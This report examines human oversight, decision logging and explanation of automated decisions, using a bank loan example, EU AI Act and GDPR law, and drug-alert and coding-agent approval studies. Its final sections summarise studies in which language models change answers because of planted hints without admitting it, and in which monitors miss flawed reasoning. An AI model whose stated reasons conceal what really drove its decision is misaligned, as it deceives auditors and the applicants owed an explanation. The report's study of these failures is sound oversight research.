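Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people usually can't provide the oversight such policies require. In Green's view, the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe to adopt. An agency can point to the employee who has the final say, and that employee may take the blame for a system that managers chose and a vendor built. Green proposed requiring agencies first to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

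Broader evidence supports Green's pessimism. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

One reply is that many experiments underestimate specialists. The bail trial partly supports this, since following the algorithm automatically would have produced more errors than the judges made without it. But the algorithm's advice did not measurably improve the judges' decisions, so a court could reasonably ask why it should use the algorithm at all. Green's proposal would require the court to answer that question before adopting the algorithm.

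Another reply is that people can use facts the model lacks, as the caseworker did with the new payslip. This is a good argument for review when the reviewer has such facts, but a weaker one when the reviewer sees only the score and the data behind it.

The disagreement also depends on what would happen without oversight. If the organisation would use the system anyway, a reviewer who catches 30 of 100 errors and introduces 20 still reduces errors slightly. But if managers approve a bad system only because a person will review its decisions, the review has helped to cause the 70 errors the reviewer misses. Robodebt shows that governments may adopt a harmful system even with very little human involvement, so removing the promise of oversight would not always stop them.

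### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software has long combined a rule check, an override and a logged reason. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software displays a warning. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, and many systems prompt for a reason.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that, between 2019 and 2021, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found an override rate of 92.2% at a Saudi hospital in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding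 a habit, so doctors miss the alerts that matter.

Doctors often have good reason to override. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts, and the software often ignored relevant facts about the patient.

Other studies have found many more bad overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of drug interaction alert overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Experts who assessed the same cases mostly agreed, so the range is probably due more to differences between the alerts, hospitals and criteria than to disagreement among experts.

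In US primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides from 2009 to 2011 and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so it doesn't represent all prescribers. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, prescribers said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but they did so in only 43 (35.5%). An auditor could not have learned this from the stated reasons alone.

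Override logs often lack a useful reason for the override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Doctors selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Few typed their own reason, and 68% of those who did entered meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

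Override counts can also be misleading because they can include cases where the doctor intends to follow the advice. At the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, doctors explained 27.1% of overrides by saying that they would adjust the dose as recommended.

More specific alerts can work better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow breakdown of these drugs. From 2020 to 2024, doctors overrode only 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% otherwise. This pattern suggests that doctors were responding to the patient's history rather than dismissing every alert, though it doesn't prove that the overrides were right.

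### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use coding agents may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't show that users were careless. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off.

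Experienced users seem to check fewer of an agent's actions beforehand and instead intervene when something seems wrong. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% as users gained experience, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. This approach is reasonable only if users can undo what the agent has already done.

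Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these participants, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. Participants caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

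Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default in August 2026. The participants worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Remedies and their costs

Reviewers can form their own opinion before they see the recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which this led to more accurate decisions and more appropriate use of AI. But it takes longer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without ever seeing a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per case, while those who received one took 28.9 seconds. If the bank's reviews slowed down by the same proportion, an office that needed 6 reviewers would need 10. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' study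 decided first, but some still switched to wrong advice.

The software can also present arguments for both possible answers. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people on difficult questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time. Seeing both arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This method may suit decisions where accepting a bad recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

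Organisations can plant cases with known errors among the real ones. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", a proposed way to monitor whether employees depend too much on AI. If the bank added 10 planted cases a day to its 500 referrals, it would have 200 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the share of errors caught to within about 7 percentage points. Reviewing them would take 40 minutes a day, and the software would have to keep the planted cases out of the payment system.

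Planted errors can be used to measure attention but may not improve it. Beck and colleagues showed half the participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three correct ones. Both groups did about equally well afterwards. But the researchers did not tell participants about the early errors, and feedback might have helped. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or the task was too hard.

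The bank could also refer fewer cases, so that reviewers have more time and see fewer false alarms. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the wording or strength of the alert may not explain the whole difference. Removing the reminders would have spared doctors 52,146 interruptions, but the 517 prescriptions that reminders stopped would have gone through.

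## What does the law require to be recorded, explained and overseen?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations to keep a log, let people overrule the software and explain their decisions when they use systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In July 2026, a few weeks before many of these duties were to take effect, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them.

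### High-risk systems and the new dates

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers listed uses such as assessing creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and selecting job applicants. The main duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The second group is AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, for which the main duties will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

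The list of uses includes the bank's credit model but not models that only detect financial fraud. Because the bank built the model for its own use, it is both the provider (the company that develops a system) and the deployer (the company that uses it). If the bank had bought the model, the vendor would be the provider and the two companies would share the duties.

The Act would also cover an agent that assessed loan applicants, whereas SR 26-2, the US bank guidance, excludes agents. The Act is less likely to cover simple fixed rules, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not meet that definition.

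Many systems already in use will also be exempt from the duties. If the bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once the bank significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Version 3.2, which the bank retired in October 2026, will never have to comply. Its successors may have to, but it is unclear from the text whether retraining the same design on newer data counts as a significant change.

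### What the Act requires

The July amendments changed the dates but not the wording of the articles in this table. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the full text of the Act with the changes marked, as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Duty | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | The credit model writes a log |
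| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Caseworkers can disregard or reverse its output |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The bank keeps the log |
| 49 | Providers register high-risk systems in an EU database; public authorities also register their use of them | The bank registers its credit model |
| 86 | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions | A refused applicant can ask the bank |

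**Logging.** Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after release and monitor its operation. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For a loan decision, Article 12 does not mention the score, the model version or the caseworker's reason. It also does not require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering.

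**Retention.** The six-month minimum is short for a loan. The borrower in the example stopped paying a year after the approval, by which time a bank that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the record. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which for a loan suggests years. Banks must keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may set a longer period, while data-protection law may require a shorter one. Providers must generally keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor could find out how a model worked long after the record of a particular decision had been deleted.

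Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to review every loan or the bank to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, although the experiments described earlier show that people with the power to override often miss errors.

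The EU database is much less detailed than the bank's own model registry, because the public can use it to see which high-risk systems exist but not which version handled a given case. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers must also register systems that fall under a listed use but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The July amendments reduced the information they have to give for these systems.

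**Explanation.** Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer what part the AI system played in reaching a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The decision must be based on the output of a system on the list of uses, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automatic, so an applicant can still ask if a caseworker reads the score of 0.18 and confirms the refusal. A good decision log would let the bank explain the system's role: the score was above the limit, old income data triggered a referral, and a caseworker made the final decision. The log would not be enough to explain the decision's main elements, because it does not show why the model produced 0.18.

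It is unclear whether Articles 49 and 86 already apply. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and neither article is in them. On a literal reading, both took effect on 2 August 2026. But both depend on which systems are high-risk, and the rules that define this are in the postponed part. The exemption for older systems is a further obstacle, so an applicant the bank refuses today should not count on Article 86.

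### What the Act leaves to standards

The Act gives little detail on what a log should look like because European lawmakers leave technical detail to standards bodies. Following a standard is voluntary, but it can make compliance easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard. If it accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following the standard meet the requirements it covers.

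ISO/IEC 24970, one of two standards on logging, is international and describes how to build a logging system. The German technology association VDE summarises the draft in *EU AI Act* (2025) and lists three triggers for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Under the draft, logs must include details of errors and how the system handled them, along with times and the components involved. In the loan case, the caseworker's approval would trigger an entry, and so would a failed attempt to fetch the customer file.

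The draft European standard, EN 18229-1, connects this method to the Act. The version that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued for comment, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on events that point to hazards, possible substantial modifications, performance after release and monitoring by the deployer. Replacing version 3.2 with version 3.3 might fall under the clause on modifications. The draft also covers storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs, and it refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division is deliberate, because the international and European bodies have agreed since 1991 not to develop the same standard twice.

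Even when both are finished, two banks could keep quite different records and still comply. VDE notes that the international draft imposes no fixed schema and offers only a sample data structure. This leaves the problem Solozobov identified, that frameworks prescribe what to record but not in what format.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for EN 18229-1. Its *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, a date set at an earlier stage of the draft.

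That leaves about six months for the Commission's review and for companies to adapt before December 2027. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that drafts for the AI Act could skip the formal vote if the comment stage went well. But according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on such a draft will be addressed only in the next version. So if someone pointed out now that EN 18229-1 overlooked an important event, companies might have to use the flawed version until the next one is published.

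### When is a score itself a decision?

The GDPR already applies to the loan. Article 22 generally forbids decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

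In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

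The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's choice had counted as a decision, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because the agency had calculated it.

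If the bank bought its default probabilities from an agency and refused nearly everyone above 0.15, the agency's probability of 0.18 would be a decision under Article 22, and the agency would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions. The bank in the example uses its own model, so its routine refusals are clearly its own automated decisions. The approved loan is different, because a caseworker looked at new evidence and did not follow the model's proposal.

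The law is hard to apply when a caseworker reviews the file but almost always agrees with the score. Guidelines adopted by the EU's data-protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token approval is not enough. The Court set no percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong. The bank's log could help by showing how often its caseworkers departed from the score, how long they took and whether they opened other documents.

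### What must the bank explain?

In February 2025, the Court addressed explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR entitles people to this information when software makes such a decision.

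The Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the income data had been recent and the bank had refused the 12,000-euro loan automatically. The bank could tell the applicant that the model estimated a default probability of 0.18, that the limit was 0.15, and that the main factors were income, existing debts and time in the current job. It could add that an income of 2,900 euros a month instead of 2,400 would have lowered the estimate to 0.13. A list of the weights in version 3.2 would be of no use to the applicant, but the bank would need a working copy of that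 version and the stored inputs to calculate the 0.13 figure, so poor records could leave it unable to give the explanation.

The words "actually applied" matter for agents. If an agent refused the loan and then wrote a convincing list of reasons, the bank could satisfy the Court's test by forwarding the list only if those reasons had determined the result.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The bank therefore couldn't refuse an explanation just because a vendor had built the model and wanted its workings kept secret. Its contract with the vendor should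 let it pass the details to an authority.

### California's four-year rule

California's rules on automated decisions in employment are more specific than the AI Act about which data to keep, but they regulate less of the process. The Civil Rights Council adopted them under the state's anti-discrimination law, and they took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them, so an employer can't avoid the rules by having a manager approve each result.

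Employers must keep such a system's input and output data for at least four years. The same applies to data used to develop the system or customise it for a particular employer. Once someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. If a company in California rejects a job applicant because of a low score, it must keep the score and the application data for eight times as long as the AI Act's minimum.

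These rules do not apply to loans. They also don't require the software to log events automatically, or the employer to appoint a human overseer or explain a rejection. Their purpose is to preserve evidence for discrimination cases, in which the employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, can also count. (California's privacy regulator adopted separate rules in 2025 that include a right to information about automated decisions, with a start date of January 2027.)

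### Who may see the logs?

| Regime | Authorities | The person affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Supervisory authorities, on a reasoned request; bodies that protect fundamental rights, through those authorities | An explanation and a right to complain, but no access to the log |
| GDPR | Data-protection authorities and courts | A copy of their own data, and an explanation if software made the decision alone |
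| California's employment rules | The Civil Rights Department, when it investigates; courts | Relevant records, through disclosure in a lawsuit |

Since the July amendments, equality bodies and similar organisations request information under the AI Act from the supervisory authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Union states that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach companies directly. An equality body that suspected that the credit model was discriminatory could therefore obtain records covering many applicants, which no single applicant could do.

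Under the GDPR, the applicant can get the parts of the log that contain their personal data, including the score. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked at their data. The Court of Justice held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but normally can't get the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights. A refused applicant might therefore learn that someone opened the file for three seconds without learning that it was caseworker 0383.

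### Was the delay justified?

The European Union says it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Going ahead in August 2026 would have raised companies' costs. A timeline published by the Council of the EU confirms that the standards were late. They were originally due in April 2025, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard on quality management as published but the one on logging as still in development, so a company that had built its logs in 2026 might have had to rebuild them a year later.

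This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Designing a medical device without knowing the technical requirements could be an expensive mistake. But a bank doesn't need a European standard to keep its existing logs for six months or to authorize its caseworkers to override a score.

The delay also enlarges the group of exempt systems. Under the old date, a private company's credit model was exempt from the Act until its next significant change if it was in service before August 2026. The new date is December 2027, so some systems introduced during the extra 16 months may never come under the rules.

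Others think the reform did too little for companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the delay only gives companies longer to prepare for rules that are still too heavy. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

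The GDPR still largely protects the loan applicant during the delay, as the delay's supporters can point out, because both judgments apply now. It helps less when a caseworker genuinely reviews the score and confirms the refusal, because Article 22 does not cover that decision and Article 86 may not yet apply. The EU is also revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EU governments agreed their own position on the wider data reform on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *Digitaler Omnibus*, 2026).

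## Does the reasoning stored in the log say why the decision was made?

European law requires the bank to explain the procedure it actually applied to an applicant, so the reasons in the log are useful only if they produced the decision. An explanation tool can estimate how much each input added to a score, and an agent writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought before it answers. Both kinds of reasons are easy to get and store, but neither is certain to match what happened inside the model.

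### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known form uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing what several players achieved together. Here the inputs are the players, and the formula divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the score of an average applicant.

Suppose the applicant who scored 0.18 on version 3.2 of the bank's model is average in everything except income and debt. The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month and owes 9,000 euros, while the average applicant earns 3,000 and owes 5,000. The software runs the model on all four combinations of these incomes and debts.

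| Income | Debt | Default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.10 (baseline) |
| Applicant's | Average | 0.14 |
| Average | Applicant's | 0.12 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.18 |

The effect of each input depends on the order in which the software swaps in the applicant's figures. If income goes first, it adds 0.04 and debt then adds another 0.04. If debt goes first, it adds only 0.02 and income then adds 0.06. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

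- Income: ½ × (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.05
- Debt: ½ × (0.02 + 0.04) = 0.03

The two shares always add up to the full difference, which is 0.08 here. With more inputs, the software averages over every possible order. The number of combinations of inputs doubles with each added input, so a model with 17 inputs has 131,072. SHAP, the most popular tool for this, often estimates the average from a sample.

Now suppose the bank compares the applicant with people it recently approved who have similar incomes. On average, they earn 2,600 euros and owe 1,000. The model gives 0.11 for their average figures, 0.12 with the applicant's income, 0.16 with the applicant's debt and 0.18 with both. By the same method, income gets 0.015 and debt gets 0.055, so debt has replaced income as the main reason.

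Both attributions are correct, but they use different baselines. Low income is the main reason this applicant scores worse than the average applicant, and debt is the main reason they score worse than approved applicants on similar pay. An entry that reads "income +0.05" therefore means little without its baseline. If the bank could choose the baseline after a complaint, it could choose which reason to give, so it should fix the baseline in advance and list it in the model registry.

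### Explanation tools disagree

Different tools can give different reasons for the same score. LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on data that included German credit records. The tools sometimes disagreed about how much a feature mattered, and even about whether it made default more or less likely.

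In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model trained on 26,064 loan applications. The two methods' lists of the ten most important features shared eight, but in a different order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Some of the difference may come from running SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50.

They also found that income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, and treated this as a sign of instability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any sensible model will lower the estimated risk for applicants with incomes above the baseline and raise it for those below.

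Their finding about previous defaults is more worrying for a bank. SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth out of 17 features, although it clearly affects credit decisions. The data also included a loan grade, which already reflected the applicant's credit history, so the default gave the model little extra information. An explanation that listed the grade and omitted the default could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant.

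Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. According to the paper, such a comparison means little unless the methods use the same baseline and the same definition of the output. But the paper cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy a small set of intuitively desirable properties all at once, so better software will not remove every disagreement.

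The reasons can also change with the type of model, even if the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models with equivalent predictions, using 24 data sets. The attributions for models built from decision trees differed systematically from those for linear models. If the bank had switched from one type to the other when it introduced version 3.3, an applicant could have received the same score as before with different stated reasons.

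An attribution can miss the only input that determines the result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models in which a single feature determines the output but has a SHAP score of zero. These artificial examples show that the error is possible, but not that it is common in credit scoring.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model simple enough to read. Pratama and Tseng cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models. In their own test, a logistic regression, which is close to a traditional scorecard, performed worse than their complex model. It would have turned away 570 of the 5,095 applicants who repaid, compared with 40 for the complex model, and missed 473 of 1,422 defaults, compared with 364. A better-designed simple model might narrow the gap, but the bank would have to test that on its own data.

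If the bank keeps the complex model, it should store enough to recalculate each attribution later. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, suggest turning this requirement into a list of records to keep, such as the training and test data, every data preparation step and the features the developers selected. To show that the method works, they rebuilt a simple regression model in a spreadsheet from its stored records. For a Shapley attribution, the bank also needs the baseline, the tool's version and the sampling seed.

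### When a language model writes up the attribution

Few applicants could understand "income +0.05", so some researchers have a language model turn such numbers into sentences. Pratama and Tseng's system gave Phi-2, a small language model, the applicant's details and the four strongest attributions, and prompted it to explain the attributions without adding anything.

In one case, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the probability of default at 0.94. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the explanation left it out and gave the applicant's age, income and venture as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, all three lowered the risk. The explanation was fluent, and a caseworker in a hurry would probably have accepted it.

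This was a single case with a small model, so it provides no error rate, and a stronger model might well copy the directions correctly. But it shows that restricting the model's instructions is not enough. Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks: the explanation may name only factors from the supplied list, it must give each one the right direction, and it must include the largest factor. If the explanation fails any check, the system should use a fixed template instead. These checks compare the text with the attributions, so they can't catch errors in the attributions.

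### Planting a hint to test a chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought seems like a better source of reasons because the model writes it before it decides. Its value depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely the stated reasoning reflects what produced the output. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they often test it by planting a hint in the prompt.

Suppose an agent refuses a loan application. A tester resubmits it with a hint, a note saying that the branch manager favours approval, and the agent approves it. The hint probably changed the decision. If the chain of thought discusses the applicant's income but not the hint, it is unfaithful. The faithfulness rate is the share of decisions changed this way in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

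In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young then tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

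Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its faithfulness rate was 39% in one and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests that the newer study's hints were more explicit, that the service providing the model may have updated it, and that the newer study used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so a bank can't assume that a published rate applies to its loan agent.

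The type of hint also made a large difference.

| Hint | Changed answers in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

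The two lowest rates are for an earlier decision and an expert's opinion. Loan files often contain both, such as a previous refusal or a manager's note, but seldom contain stolen answers. If the results carry over to loans, chains of thought may be least faithful about the influences a bank's auditor is most likely to look for.

The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor's opinion, it was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the answer depended on the hint, and 97.3% when any clear reference to the professor counted. Most models evidently mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. An auditor who searched the log for the word "manager" could likewise mistake a mention for a reason.

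Young ran each version of a question only once, so some of the changes may have been due to chance, and a model can't fairly be called unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI deals with this. It runs each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it, then subtracts the rate of a given answer without the hint from the rate with it. If the loan agent approved an application in 6 of 30 runs without the manager's note and in 21 of 30 with it, the effect would be 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the note would account for about 15 of the 21 approvals.

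Even this can mislead if testers keep only the questions where the hint seems to work, because some of those results will be due to chance. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the runs to choose the questions and the rest to measure the effect. With the old method, one of OpenAI's models had seemed to become harder to monitor during training. The new method showed that the hint hardly affected the model any more, so too little of the effect was left to measure.

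A much stronger model can still give reasons that leave out the real influence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test on health questions in which a planted change shifted the model's answers. The reasons in the chain of thought often seemed unrelated to the change, even when the chain of thought was long. However, Astra's final answers, which a log of only the chain of thought would omit, cited the planted information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

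### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A correct decision is also poor evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with artificial school mathematics problems. Because software generates the problems, the quantities each step needs are known, and a program can check every line of a solution. The researchers trained small language models only on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

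| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, just over half of the invalid solutions contained no arithmetic mistake or undefined term. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step and still ended with the right number. An agent adding up an applicant's debts could make the same kind of mistake by using a credit card's limit instead of its balance. If both are 2,000 euros, the total is still right, and an auditor would notice the error only by comparing the reasoning with the credit file. If the next applicant has a limit of 5,000 euros and a balance of zero, the same mistake would overstate their debts by 5,000 euros.

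Reasoning can also help a model without making sense to a reader. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in the training solutions. The model then wrote scrambled text too, and none of its solutions passed the checks. Yet it correctly answered 74.9% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model trained to answer without any working.

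They also trained a model on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It solved 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations, which they present as a sign that written steps can be "pure ritual". Their results support this, because the model without written steps did slightly better, at 87.6%. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without them.

These models had 124 million parameters and were trained only on this kind of problem, so the percentages don't apply to commercial agents. An invalid solution may also be faithful, since the model may have actually made the mistake it wrote down. But the models' reasoning became less reliable as the problems grew longer than those in training, even though the models had seen only valid reasoning and had no incentive to hide anything. A bank that has checked its agent's reasoning on ordinary loans should check it again before using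 the agent for unusual ones.

### A chain of thought can be useful without being faithful

Guan and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the wrong goal for safety work because it is too strict and may be impossible to measure. They study monitorability, which is how well a reader of the stated reasoning can detect a given kind of behaviour. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but anyone who knows this fact can still follow it.

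For the loan log, the two properties serve different purposes. If the bank only wants to know whether its agent ever approves loans against policy, a monitor must be able to spot this in the chains of thought. If a refused applicant asks why, the bank needs the actual reasons, so it is not enough that a monitor can catch misconduct.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn against using evidence of faithfulness as evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. In their first study, open models looked for security flaws in computer code, and a jury of three OpenAI models assessed the analyses. Although the jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer, its assessments of one model's analyses were exactly right in only 42% of cases. Labelling every analysis "correct"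 would have been right in 53%. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, a model wrote that certain characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury, made up of GPT-5.4 and two weaker models, unanimously accepted this even though it had all the material it needed to find the error. A human expert saw that the described mechanism was impossible. Stronger monitors would probably do better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

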